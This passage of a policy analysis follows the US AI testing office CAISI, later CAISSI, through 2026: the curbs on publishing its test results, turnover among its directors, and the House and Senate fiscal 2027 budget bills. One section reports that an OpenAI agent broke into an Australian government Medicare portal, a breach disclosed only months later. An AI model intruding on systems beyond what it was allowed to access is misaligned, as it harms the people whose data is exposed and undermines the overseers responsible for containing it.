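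The order came with no money. Like Biden, Trump made his instructions "subject to the availability of appropriations." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that he relied on existing appropriations, which left it unclear how agencies would pay for new duties. One of these was a clearinghouse at the Treasury to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for fiscal 2027. Trump also gave urgent AI security work to powerful departments without new money, so the thin funding was not peculiar to an office that many Republicans associated with Biden.

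The Congressional Research Service also describes a shift of emphasis from safety, in the sense of making systems act in line with human values, toward protection against threats such as cyberattacks. It notes that major developers could decline to take part in a voluntary scheme and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to an advanced model with strong hacking abilities. Officials were evidently willing to act on a measured capability before seeing damage, and to use compulsion when they thought it necessary.

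### The dispute over publication

On June 9, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI on national security grounds and that officials had directed the center to stop publishing the results of its tests of advanced models.

Ted Budd objected on June 26 in a letter to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential, but wrote that open findings helped researchers outside the government and that companies had come to trust NIST's experts. He said the DeepSeek studies had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

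He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible," publish its research. He did not ask for more money for CAISI, and his seat on the Commerce Committee gave him no direct say over its funding. Still, the letter is one of the few times a member of Congress defended the office by citing its test results.

The halt was not complete. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. That fits a policy of still publishing results on Chinese models while keeping those on American models private, but one document is not enough to establish such a policy. By November the center had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The AP reporter dated Congress's questions to August, two months after Budd's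 letter.

Secrecy also affects the center's budget. Members of Congress with the right clearance may be able to see classified results, but other members cannot, and neither can the companies and advocacy groups that had lobbied for NIST since 2024. A testing office that publishes nothing has to ask for money without showing its results. Supporters could previously answer the charge of speculation by showing skeptics a report with numbers.

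### Directors and the White House

The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director.

Trump's September 29 order on the term "super intelligence" then gave the office its third name, CAISSI. Its listed duties stayed the same, so this renaming changed less than the one in 2025. The change in who directed the office mattered more. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

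Critics feared that political officials could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which had led the 2024 campaign for NIST's budget, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. That campaign had relied mainly on NIST's reputation for neutrality, an argument that is weaker for an office that answers to the president's staff. That arrangement also makes Cruz's 2024 complaint about White House control better founded, although he was referring to Biden's officials.

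Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They had some grounds for this. Kratsios had told lawmakers earlier in 2026 that CAISI would benefit from more resources, FedScoop reported, and as science adviser he can press for a budget more effectively than an office several levels down in the Commerce Department. By August, OpenAI was also asking policymakers for more money for the center, but the allocation had not risen by early December. The same article puts the British institute's annual budget at about eight times the American one, which implies roughly $80 million.

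### Harm from an AI agent

In June 2026, less than two years after Cruz called the existential dangers of AI theoretical, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

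The breach was an observed harm of a kind the institute's first defenders could not cite. It had an identifiable victim and, unlike the Robert Williams case, involved a general model. It is also relevant to automated hacking, one of the abilities in Biden's definition of a dangerous model.

If the direct effects were as minor as the prime minister said, the case shows that a company can lose control of an agent but gives little evidence of how bad the consequences could become. It does not prove the larger fears, and Cruz could still have called extinction theoretical.

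The incident also falls only partly within CAISSI's job. The center tests what a model can do, by agreement with its developer. The failure in Australia was at least as much about how a company contains and supervises its own agents, and how quickly it admits what happened. The center's listed duties do not include containment. A member of Congress alarmed by the breach might reasonably have concluded that the country needed a regulator with power over companies. Some evidently did, since three bills proposing one were circulating by early December.

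Trump responded in September by asking AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. He also asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. The Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. An office with testers and existing agreements with developers would have been an obvious candidate to do so.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

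The administration requested $853.9 million for NIST in fiscal 2027, 54 percent less than the year before, according to April 2026 calculations by the Congressional Research Service. The research account would fall from $1,249.2 million to $729.2 million, though the larger figure included local projects. These totals give no sign that the White House considered NIST's measurement work a priority, whatever Kratsios thought of CAISI.

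The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13 on a party-line vote. Democrats objected to provisions on the Commerce and Justice departments, according to Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. In its summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the committee put the total at $77.3 billion, $670 million less than in 2026, and spoke of returning agencies to their "core missions" and countering "Communist China." The committee voted a month before the Medicare breach, so it could not have cited the breach. The full House had not passed the bill by mid-November.

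The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) could have taken the breach into account, since it released its text on November 12, about two months after Australia learned of it. The committee proposed $81.1 billion in all, $3.7 billion more than the House committee. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, published by the Republican majority, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. That is well below the 2026 total if it covers the whole agency, but a much smaller cut if it covers only the research account.

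The majority justified NIST's money as a way to keep the United States "at the forefront" of fields including quantum science, AI and advanced manufacturing. That justification did not mention CAISI, an AI incident or a test result. The introduction to the Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement likewise describes AI as one of several strategic fields in which research makes the country more competitive. The committee wrote of "emerging threats" a few paragraphs earlier, but only to explain the Justice Department's needs.

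The committee had not cited the most relevant observed harm to date in its public argument for funding NIST. These public justifications are short, so the omission is weak evidence of what individual senators believed. House and Senate appropriators were still giving the reason senators gave in January 2024, when they asked for the first $10 million.

The committee proposed $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, up from $235 million in 2026. The administration had requested even more. The bureau enforces export controls, and according to the summary, the money would protect advanced technologies from foreign adversaries. The increase alone is about 18 times CAISI's annual maximum. The bureau has legal powers, an established staff and a task that both parties understand, all of which may have helped. Still, the proposal is evidence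 against the idea that appropriators pay only to address damage they have already seen, because export controls are meant to prevent future damage.

In the week after the Senate text appeared, the administration added to the demands on the budget by raising its request for air traffic control from $30.1 billion to $50.1 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The group, which campaigns for research funding, found that the Senate would keep most civilian research close to its 2026 level. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported that the Senate, unlike the House, proposed modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programs.

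In early December, the House and Senate had not agreed on a final bill, and a continuing resolution was funding the government until December 11. CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its funding had been at or near $10 million, the amount Biden's officials first obtained for it, for three years in a row, and it was starting a fourth year at that level.
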